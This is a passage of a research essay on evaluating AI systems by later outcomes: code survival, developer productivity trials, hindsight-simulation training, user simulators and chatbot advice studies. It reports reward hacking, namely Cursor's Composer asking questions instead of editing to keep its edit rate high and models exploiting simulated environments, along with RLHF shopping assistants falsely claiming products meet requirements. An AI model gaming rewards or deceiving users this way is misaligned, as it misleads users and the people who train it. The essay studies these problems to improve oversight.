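The exploit also makes the A/B result harder to interpret. If Composer asked questions on the 30 hard tasks above instead of making edits, the share of its edits that persist would rise from 69% to 90%, but users would get six fewer edits they wanted. The 2.28% gain would be more convincing alongside the number of edits in each group.

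### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between recording a response and calculating a reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than on a benchmark, where it raises the model's score, because users who need working code will object. Jackson and colleagues regard each attempted exploit as a bug report.

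In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and tries tricks to get a better reward there. Training on real use removes the difference between simulated and real environments.

However, both exploits arose with real users. People who received a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor discarded those examples, so the model couldn't learn from their reaction. The researchers say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want", and in these two cases it didn't. Users can correct a model only if they notice the fault and their reaction affects the reward.

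Users may not notice a faulty edit for weeks. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that GitHub's Copilot made to a test script in Intel's librealsense project. The edit replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, which caused an error when the script ran. The faulty code stayed for over three weeks before a maintainer fixed it. A reward based on the first hour could have counted that edit as a success.

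Liu and colleagues also ran automatic checkers on code before and after some 300,000 AI-written changes. Of the introduced problems they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. However, 89% of all the problems they found were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but may never cause an error.

### How long AI-written code lasts

Open-source projects keep a public history of every change, so researchers can follow code for months. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines that people and AI agents had added to 215 projects. They measured how long each line lasted, from when the project accepted it until somebody changed or deleted it. They treated lines still unchanged at the end of 2025 as censored, because their full lifetimes were unknown. The shares below give every accepted contribution equal weight, regardless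 of length.

| Who wrote the line | Changed within 14 days | Changed by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.6% | 34.5% |
| Agents working under supervision, mainly Copilot and Codex | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks | 12.0% | 38.0% |

Among lines that changed, the median time to change was 40 days. These figures are measured from a later point than Cursor's, so they leave out edits that a user undid before submitting the code.

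How long agents' code lasts compared with people's depends heavily on the method of analysis. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers analyzed their data in 88 ways. Code from supervised agents lasted longer than human code more often than chance would explain. Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, but only if each line counted as independent evidence. One update can rewrite thousands of lines, and when the researchers allowed for this, the number fell to three. Comparisons within the same project showed no difference.

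Whether code survives is also an ambiguous sign of its quality. A line may last because it works or because nobody runs it, and developers may change it because the project is growing. In the first study, 36% of updates to agent-written code were bug fixes and 38% were improvements or new features.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed 182 projects for a year and found no significant difference in how quickly agent-written and human-written lines changed overall. But bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human-written lines. When Rahman and colleagues applied this design to their own data, the result for fixes depended on how they classified the updates.

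In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used human reviewers and a language model to check whether each fix repaired the earlier contribution. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' contributions needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' contributions. Half of the month's fixes came in the first week.

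A company like Cursor could therefore learn a lot by checking a random sample of kept edits after a week and again after a month. It would have to handle fixes carefully, because in the same study, about 70% of the fixes to an agent's code came from the agent that wrote it. If every edit that survived its first hour earned a reward, an agent could be rewarded for introducing a bug and again for fixing it.

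A user may also keep an edit that creates extra work for the colleagues who review it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more updates needed revision.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Even experienced developers can misjudge whether a coding tool is helping them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 developers in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

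The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. At that rate, a job that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Yet many kept using Cursor, and some said working with AI took less effort. Less effort is a real benefit, but a company looking at its retention figures could easily have wrongly concluded that the AI made developers faster.

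METR began a second trial in August 2025 and did not find the same slowdown, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both margins of error included zero.

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

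In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR (2026) warns that these answers may be inflated. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of value.

A newer pilot, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids self-reports by giving everyone the same task, which is to speed up a program that trains a model. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how long the work would take without AI.

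### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Cursor would then get feedback less often, but they think it would be clearer, because users would be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. Someone who asked for a payment page can try to pay with it, and would notice if the agent had only asked clarifying questions instead of building the page.

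One verdict would have to cover hundreds of actions, though. In its simulated training, Cursor already gives every step of a long task the same final reward, including the summaries that Composer writes to keep track of its work. Good steps in a failed task therefore get the same low reward as the bad ones. These errors average out over many tasks, but there would be fewer verdicts to average.

Longer tasks are also harder to fit into the five-hour cycle. By the time a user sees the result of a six-hour task, Cursor may have replaced the version that started it. The company would have to slow the cycle or train on feedback about an older model, which it has so far tried to avoid.

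## Feedback given after a simulated outcome

The maker of a shopping assistant may never learn whether a customer liked the television the assistant recommended, whereas Cursor can check an edit within the hour. One alternative is Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, described in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). After a chat, a language model simulates what the user does and how it turns out, and the rater sees the result before judging the assistant.

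### A forecast that the assistant can inflate

When people rate a shopping assistant at the end of a chat, they don't yet have the television it helped them choose. Their rating depends on how good they expect the television to be, and that expectation is based largely on what the assistant has just told them. The assistant can therefore earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic.

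To make this precise, let s be the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and let z be the user's state of mind after the chat. EU(s, z) is the benefit to expect if the world is in state s and the user acts on z. Then

foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is how likely the user thinks s is after the chat. P(s | w) is the probability a world model assigns to s, given its own information w. A world model is a system that predicts what will happen, in this case a language model.

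The user's state of mind affects EU in both formulas, as it should, because advice works by changing what people do. But in the foresight value, the chat also changes how likely a good result seems. Liang and colleagues argue that the hindsight value avoids this even with an imperfect world model, as long as w doesn't depend on what the assistant said. Engineers can ensure this by leaving the chat out of the world model's prompt. The assistant then gains nothing by exaggerating, since that doesn't change P.

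Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The customer will buy a television if the assistant falsely claims it has 8K, and will leave if the assistant admits that none does.

| Who forecasts the result | Value of the false claim | Value of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, 95% sure after the chat that the television has 8K | +0.9 | 0 |
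| An accurate world model | −1 | 0 |
| A world model that gives the television a 30% chance of having 8K | −0.4 | 0 |
| A world model that gives it a 60% chance | +0.2 | 0 |

The third world model is wrong but still favors honesty. The fourth also meets the independence condition but rewards the false claim. Under this condition, the assistant can't gain by influencing the forecast, but it can still gain from errors that were already there.

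Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that comes from looking only N steps ahead. The measured difference between two assistants is within

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference, where γ (below 1) discounts later rewards, as in Pinterest's formula. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from −1 to 1, the bound is 6.3 for ten steps and 0.09 for fifty. The proof deals only with consequences that arrive too late to count, and it takes for granted that the simulated ones are right.

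### The shopping task

Each simulated shop offers three versions of a product, with a price and eight features for each. The assistant can see the whole list. The customer needs one particular feature and has to ask about it, then buys one of the three or nothing. The "true utility" of the decision is

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

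In one example, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. Buying C scores 1,438/1,438 = 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. Buying B scores −1 if it turns out not to have 8K. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said B had 8K and was the cheapest, so the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

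A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It chatted, chose a product and then judged which of two shops had served it better. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train each assistant. They call the version with immediate judgments RLHF, although a model rather than people made the judgments. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement before judging the shops. In a third version, "oracle hindsight", the customer got full information about the options.

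The researchers trained Llama-2-7B mainly with two methods, PPO and DPO. PPO first trains a separate model to predict the customer's preferences, then trains the assistant to score well on those predictions. DPO trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. The ratings below run from −1 to 1.

| When the customer judges | Rating (PPO) | True utility (PPO) | Rating (DPO) | True utility (DPO) |
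|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| After learning about the purchase | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| After learning about all the options | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A rating of 0.97 equals 4.94 out of 5. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers made one. An assistant that told every customer to buy nothing would have scored 0.

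Hindsight training did only slightly better than that. If listings are equally likely to confirm a feature, deny it or leave it out, about 70% of shops have at least one suitable product, and perfect advice would score about 0.70. The assistants trained with hindsight mostly stopped giving harmful advice, but they did not become very good at giving helpful advice.

Llama-3-8B followed the same pattern in the shopping task, though Liang and colleagues show those results only as graphs. Training it on immediate feedback also raised ratings but lowered utility in two other tasks, recommending restaurants and online courses. Hindsight training raised utility in both.

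Some of the effect carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, average accuracy on the hallucination tasks was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training. The change in sycophancy, measured by how far answers shifted to suit a user's stated preferences, was much smaller. It was 68.5% for the original model, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after hindsight training.

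### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and they received replies the assistant had written in advance. They chose whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

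| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings at the end of the chat would have seen no meaningful difference between the two assistants. Yet the averages and standard deviations of utility imply that about half of the first group bought an unsuitable product, compared with 6% to 15% of the second.

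The reported p-values are tiny, but they were calculated as if each participant were separate evidence about the assistants. Because the replies were written in advance, the study tested each assistant on only ten scenarios. According to Liang and colleagues, the assistant trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios and the other assistant in none. A difference that large would happen by chance only about once in 1,400 trials, so the difference between these two assistants is convincing. It is less certain that the difference would be as large for other products.

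*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found a similar problem with ratings in customer service. Three people rated 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers without knowing whether the agent had done the task. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. An AI judge that could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions did better. In a larger set where the agent failed in 40.2% of conversations, only 20% of those the judge approved were failures. This supports showing raters more than the conversation, although the human raters were reading transcripts and had no purchase of their own at stake.

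*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing explanation for such gaps. In the study, 451 people played the customer in an earlier version of the same kind of test. Again, the automatic check of success had little to do with how people judged the service, but the paper attributes this to the check itself, which requires the database to end up in one exact state and so can mark a reasonable alternative solution as a failure. A rating given after an outcome has the same weakness if the outcome is defined too narrowly.

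### Consequences missing from the simulation

The shopping study took participants about five minutes, including the outcome, which was a message saying whether the product met a requirement the researchers had assigned. Participants didn't buy a television or use one at home. The study is a fair test of whether people change their ratings when they learn that an assistant misled them, but it can't show whether a five-minute simulation predicts how they would feel after living with a real purchase.

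Even within the task, the customer learns only about the product they bought. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only A, so the customer bought it. The utility is 770/950 = 0.81, but the customer couldn't know that they had overpaid by $180. People in the human study who bought nothing learned nothing further, so an assistant could wrongly tell them that no product was suitable and lose no points in the second rating.

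Oracle hindsight would catch both mistakes, but it is easy to provide only because a shop has a complete list of products. A world model that can read the list just has to look up the answer. In the January 2025 version of the paper, Liang and colleagues write that the system gave the customer the true outcome. In the later version, they write that Llama-3.1-70B simulated the outcome, but the main results are the same, so those results may contain few of the errors that a simulator would make on a harder problem.

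The best evidence on weaker simulators is a test in which Llama-2-7B acted as its own world model. Utility with PPO was 0.12 instead of 0.18, so the method still worked with a less accurate simulation of this task.

Router repair would be a harder test because there is no list of which advice will work. Suppose restarting the router fixes 60% of cases and a factory reset fixes 40%, but the simulator predicts 60% and 75%. Training would shift the assistant toward factory resets, even if it never exaggerated. The assistant and the simulator may also have learned the same mistake from the same websites, so the simulator would predict that the bad advice works. Leaving the chat out of the simulator's prompt wouldn't help with either problem.

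### How faithful are simulated users?

In hindsight training, a language model also has to predict what the user will do and how they will rate the result. Liang and colleagues checked these predictions on ten scenarios from their training data, each judged by 30 people. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's with 95% accuracy. This is encouraging, but a model with a true agreement rate of 80% would still match the majority in all ten scenarios about 11% of the time.

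Zhou and colleagues found larger differences when they compared 31 simulators with real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the agent too generously. One simulator, GPT-5.1, overestimated the overall score by 18% of the rating scale. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

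If a simulated customer overrated every shop equally, its preference between two shops wouldn't change, but uneven errors could change it. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. They were also the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an assistant trained on simulated customers could serve those users worst.

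One way to test a user simulator is to train an assistant with it and see whether the assistant improves. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks. When the simulator was an ordinary model told to act like a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance. When the simulator had first been trained on real users' messages, the figure was 58.1%. Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator made no significant difference on a benchmark of real requests, but using a larger model for the simulator trained on real messages did help.

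Liang and colleagues used the first kind of simulator, a model told to play a customer, and their human study shows that this can work for shopping. Findings from Suh and colleagues suggest a possible reason. The choice of simulator made no significant difference on math and coding requests, which tend to have right answers, and it made the most difference on creative writing. Choosing a television with a required feature is more like a math problem than deciding whether to confront a friend is.

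The two groups' results also suggest that resembling people and being useful for training are different qualities. Suh and colleagues built their better simulator much like UserLM-8B, but UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the models that only received instructions. The models and tasks differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they do make it risky to choose a simulator by its similarity score alone.

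Some results are more favorable to simulation. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) reports that people choosing from fixed answers agreed with each other 72.2% of the time, and that simulated users agreed with people 67.7% to 70.7% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the simulators, because the researchers scored them only on questions where the people had agreed, which were probably easier. Individual tastes are harder to predict. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges predicted which parts of personalized research reports real users had liked, but none did better than always guessing the more common answer.

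### Extensions, and the alternative of waiting

No independent group appears to have repeated the hindsight experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up that uses the same shopping data, finds that RLHF makes models markedly more indifferent to the truth and increases "paltering", or misleading people with technically true statements. This adds to the evidence of the problem but doesn't retest hindsight feedback as a remedy.

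In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to rate each reply as well as respond to it. Using those ratings as rewards worked about as well as using a separate AI judge and cut the computing needed by more than half. But the ratings correlated only 0.39 to 0.45 with the test labels, which another model, Gemini, had produced by reading chat logs. The ratings also concern the reply the user has just read. Turning them into hindsight ratings would require simulating what happened after the user left.

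Waiting for the real outcome avoids the simulator's mistakes. An early version of *RLHS* credited its improvement to "simply delaying human feedback". *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026) applies a similar idea to supply chains, using a language model to score each decision immediately and again once later effects have appeared. A cheap contract can score well when a company signs it, then score badly months later when new tariffs arrive.

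But waiting means that labels arrive late and some users never answer, as in the earlier cases. A simulator can produce a label for every user within seconds, including those who leave without giving feedback. It can also give the same simulated customer two different answers and compare the results, which nobody can do with a real person. It can show the consequences of dangerous advice without anyone following it.

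A company could combine the two by checking the simulator against a random sample of real users:

corrected estimate = average simulated outcome for everyone + average of (real − simulated) in the sample

Suppose the simulator predicts that 90% of 1,000 routers work after the user follows Assistant A's advice. The company phones 100 users at random and reaches them all. The simulator had predicted that 92 of their routers would work, but only 82 do. It overestimated by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80%. If its only mistakes are predicting that a router works when it doesn't, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 8 for the phone calls alone.

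The calls would also show which kinds of advice the simulator overrates, so that the company could stop using the simulator to train the assistant on those kinds. The company could call the day after the assistant gave advice about a router, but it might have to wait weeks after advice about a job or a relationship before there was a result to ask about.

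## Personal advice from chatbots, checked weeks later

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had 2,302 British adults talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes, most of them about a personal problem. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 95% returned to answer more questions two to three weeks later.

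Participants first chose to discuss their health, career or relationships and answered questions about that topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In eight versions, the chatbot gave advice on the chosen topic. These versions covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether they included personal information about the participant. In the ninth version, the control, roughly 250 people talked about a hobby or interest instead.

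### Who followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two settings made no reliable difference.

Nobody checked these reports. People may say they followed advice because they think the researchers hope so, or because they did something they would have done anyway. Comparing them with the hobby group partly accounts for this, since the same biases should inflate that group's figure too. But trying a new board game differs from asking for a raise, so the 16-point gap doesn't only reflect how persuasive the chatbot was.

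People who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to say weeks later that they had. A measure of engagement, which combined the number of messages, questions and objections, did not predict whether people later reported following the advice.

### Whether it helped

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep, anxiety and social life into one well-being score. Participants filled in the questionnaires before the chat, right after it and at the follow-up.

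| When | Well-being, advice groups compared with hobby group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the chat | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to +0.04 |

People who talked about a problem felt slightly worse afterwards than people who talked about a hobby, but the difference later disappeared. At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had their personal information did slightly better (by 0.05) than those whose chatbot didn't, but no better than the hobby group.

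People who followed the personal advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up, but the difference was 0.17 in the hobby group, which served as the control. Without a control group, a company could easily have reported the first difference as a success. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion helps people, or perhaps people who were ready to change something were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The trial can't separate these explanations because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to follow advice.

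Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety. The rates were similar in every group, including the control group, which discussed hobbies. Without that comparison, a survey of chatbot users would have made these rates look alarming.

The comparison with the hobby group can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so if both kinds of chat had helped equally, there would be no difference between the groups. A general well-being score may also miss specific benefits. For example, someone who finally has a mole examined has gained a good deal, even if they sleep no better that month.

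*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that people were happier right after talking to a chatbot than after writing a journal entry on the same topic, especially a topic like depression or guilt. The choice of comparison probably explains this more positive result, since writing alone about feeling low is much easier to beat than a chat about hobbies. The study didn't follow people after that, so it doesn't show how long the happiness lasted.

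### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from formal and distant to chatty and emotionally invested. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

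In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between warm and cold at any stage. Asking people on the first day which chatbot was more helpful would have given a company a better forecast than asking which was more engaging.

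The warm versions also improved people's mood right after a chat, by about 2.5 points on average. After a month, there was no detectable difference in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or in social health. Yet people who had used the warm versions felt sadder when the conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship. A chatbot judged by return visits might therefore score higher for being warm, as it might for flattering users.

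This trial, too, mainly compares chatbots with one another. A second group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later, but the researchers didn't assign people to groups at random.

### A breakup chatbot and the people who got over it anyway

The most encouraging result comes from a smaller trial with a narrower aim. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested an app called overit on 254 adults in the United States and Britain. In one conversation of about 20 minutes, the chatbot asks about the breakup, looks for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough" and challenges it. The control group only filled in surveys. Both groups started at about 35 or 36 points on a 16-item test of breakup distress.

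| Average fall in distress since the start | Chatbot | Surveys only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 9.2 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| After about a month | 9.8 | 7.3 | 2.6 |

Chatbot users' advantage over non-users fell from 0.70 standard deviations after a week to 0.26 after a month, though it was still statistically significant. Over the month, users improved by 9.8 points and people who never used the chatbot improved by 7.3, so most of the users' recovery would have happened without it. A company that surveyed only its own users would have credited the chatbot with all 9.8 points.

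Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing the eventual outcome. A few easier weeks would still be a benefit. But a company that checked only once, after six months, might find no difference and conclude that the app was useless.

Early answers gave some indication of later benefit here. People who reported a sudden insight right after the session showed a further fall in distress of about 4 points at the one-week follow-up, after adjusting for group. The chatbot group was also more willing to recommend the app (7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.8), though the control group had only received questionnaires from it.

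The comparison favors the chatbot in other ways. Its users saw a "recovery score" that the control group didn't, and any sympathetic conversation might have helped as much. A third of participants skipped the one-week test. The researchers sent the one-month questionnaire only to people who had completed the first day's survey. This left out 27 of the 121 people in the chatbot group, some of whom may have quit the conversation because they disliked it.

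A six-week trial of the well-being app Flourish had a similar design and result. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, divided 486 American students between the app and a waiting list. Users reported slightly more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging, but no less depression or anxiety. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third holds shares in it.

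The two trials that compared a chatbot with nothing found benefits, and the two that compared it mainly with another chatbot conversation did not. The trials differ in too many other ways to establish that the control group explains the different results. But a chatbot company planning a trial should know that its choice of control group may determine whether it finds a benefit.

### When most people don't come back

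Attrition, the loss of participants between one survey and the next, was severe in a year-long study of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users but only 439 of them again about a year later.

Few of the people who didn't answer the follow-up had refused. The researchers had recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active there. More than nine in ten of the roughly 480 who were still active answered. Hinge also has trouble reaching people who have deleted its app.

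The odds of returning for the second survey were 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher well-being at the start, and 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use. Comparing the raw averages can therefore mislead. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 in the second. Some of that fall may be real, but some of it arose because happier people were less likely to return.

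Attrition harms a randomized trial most when it differs between the groups. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that students who revised for science exams with an AI tutor scored 2.56 marks more than students who revised as usual. But 33.2% of the students who revised as usual missed the final test, compared with 27.7% of those who used the tutor. If the roughly 26 extra students missing from the usual-revision group would each have scored 20 marks, well above their group's average of 11.4, the tutor's advantage would shrink to about 1.9 marks. Equal attrition can also bias the result, for example if the weakest students drop out of the tutor group and the strongest drop out of the other.

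### What a selection correction assumes

The weighting that feeds use for unanswered surveys corrects only for differences the company has recorded. Zhang and colleagues used a method from the economist James Heckman that also tries to allow for unrecorded ones. It starts with a model of who returns:

P(person returns) = Φ(index)

Here the index adds up recorded traits such as age, well-being and chatbot use, each with its own weight, and Φ turns the total into a probability using the normal curve. The method then adds a term to the prediction for people who did return:

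expected outcome = ordinary prediction + ρ × σ × λ

λ = φ(index) / Φ(index)

φ is the height of the normal curve, and σ is the spread of outcomes that the recorded traits don't explain. The number ρ is the correlation between the unrecorded reasons for returning and the unrecorded influences on the outcome. λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is large for people who returned against the odds, since they probably had strong unrecorded reasons to do so.

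| Predicted chance of returning | λ | Correction if ρ = 0.3 and σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 37% | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.53 |

In their models of later chatbot use, Zhang and colleagues estimated ρ at between 0.29 and 0.37. This positive correlation means that the unrecorded factors that made people more likely to return to the study were also associated with heavier chatbot use. The returners' unadjusted answers would therefore overstate chatbot use among all participants a year later.

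The correction assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a normal curve, which nobody can check for the people who are missing. It also works much better if some recorded trait affects whether people return but has no direct effect on the outcome. Otherwise the estimate depends almost entirely on the exact shape of λ. The best candidate here is the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific, since an increase of one standard deviation doubled the odds of returning. But this number may be directly related to one of the outcomes, seeing people in person, because someone who answers surveys all day may do less of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't remove all the bias.

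The main finding is that people who kept using the chatbots intensively had lower well-being, which was mostly associated with spending less time with other people. The link is small, and the second survey measured chatbot use, well-being and time with others all at once, so loneliness may just as easily lead people to use chatbots as result from using them.

### Keeping the people who quit

Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. The researchers kept them in the main analysis, recording their chatbot use as zero and their well-being as they reported it. A survey of current users would have left them out, and so could have overestimated or underestimated the group's well-being. Suppose the 331 who kept using the chatbots averaged 4 out of 7 for well-being, which is the figure a survey of current users would give. The average for all 439 would be about 4.5 if the other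 108 had quit because they had found friends and now averaged 6, but about 3.5 if they had quit because the chatbot made them miserable and now averaged 2.

A trial should also count people who are offered the product but never use it. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients before their appointments at a large public hospital in China. The trial covered more than 10,000 visits, and only 17% of those with access used the chatbot. These users were younger than the rest and more often male, employed and new to the hospital, so comparing them with other patients would have mixed the chatbot's effect with those differences. The researchers instead compared everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who wasn't.

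The offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, the whole difference comes from the 17%, so the effect on them is

4.6 / 0.17 = 27 percentage points fewer prescriptions

### Health results

These changes went in the same direction as the chatbot's advice, which usually included warnings about medicines but rarely about tests. It is less clear whether patients were healthier. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a result on the edge of statistical significance. As with support bots, those who didn't return may have recovered or gone elsewhere.

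Patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although these survey estimates are imprecise. A hospital that judged the chatbot by patient satisfaction would probably drop it. That could be a mistake if the prescriptions they didn't get were for unnecessary antibiotics, but not if they needed them.

A trial in Kenya measured health more directly, though the AI advised clinicians rather than patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without an assistant that commented on their notes. They then checked 9,691 patients for treatment failure within 14 days, with experts deciding which events counted as failures.

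Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore didn't show that the assistant helped, but it makes a large benefit or harm unlikely.

Earlier results had looked much better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of nearly the same tool in the same clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, and every clinician surveyed said the tool had improved their care. In the trial, experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups. The assistant may well have improved clinicians' decisions without making much difference to patients within two weeks, because most people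 with a cough or a fever get better anyway.

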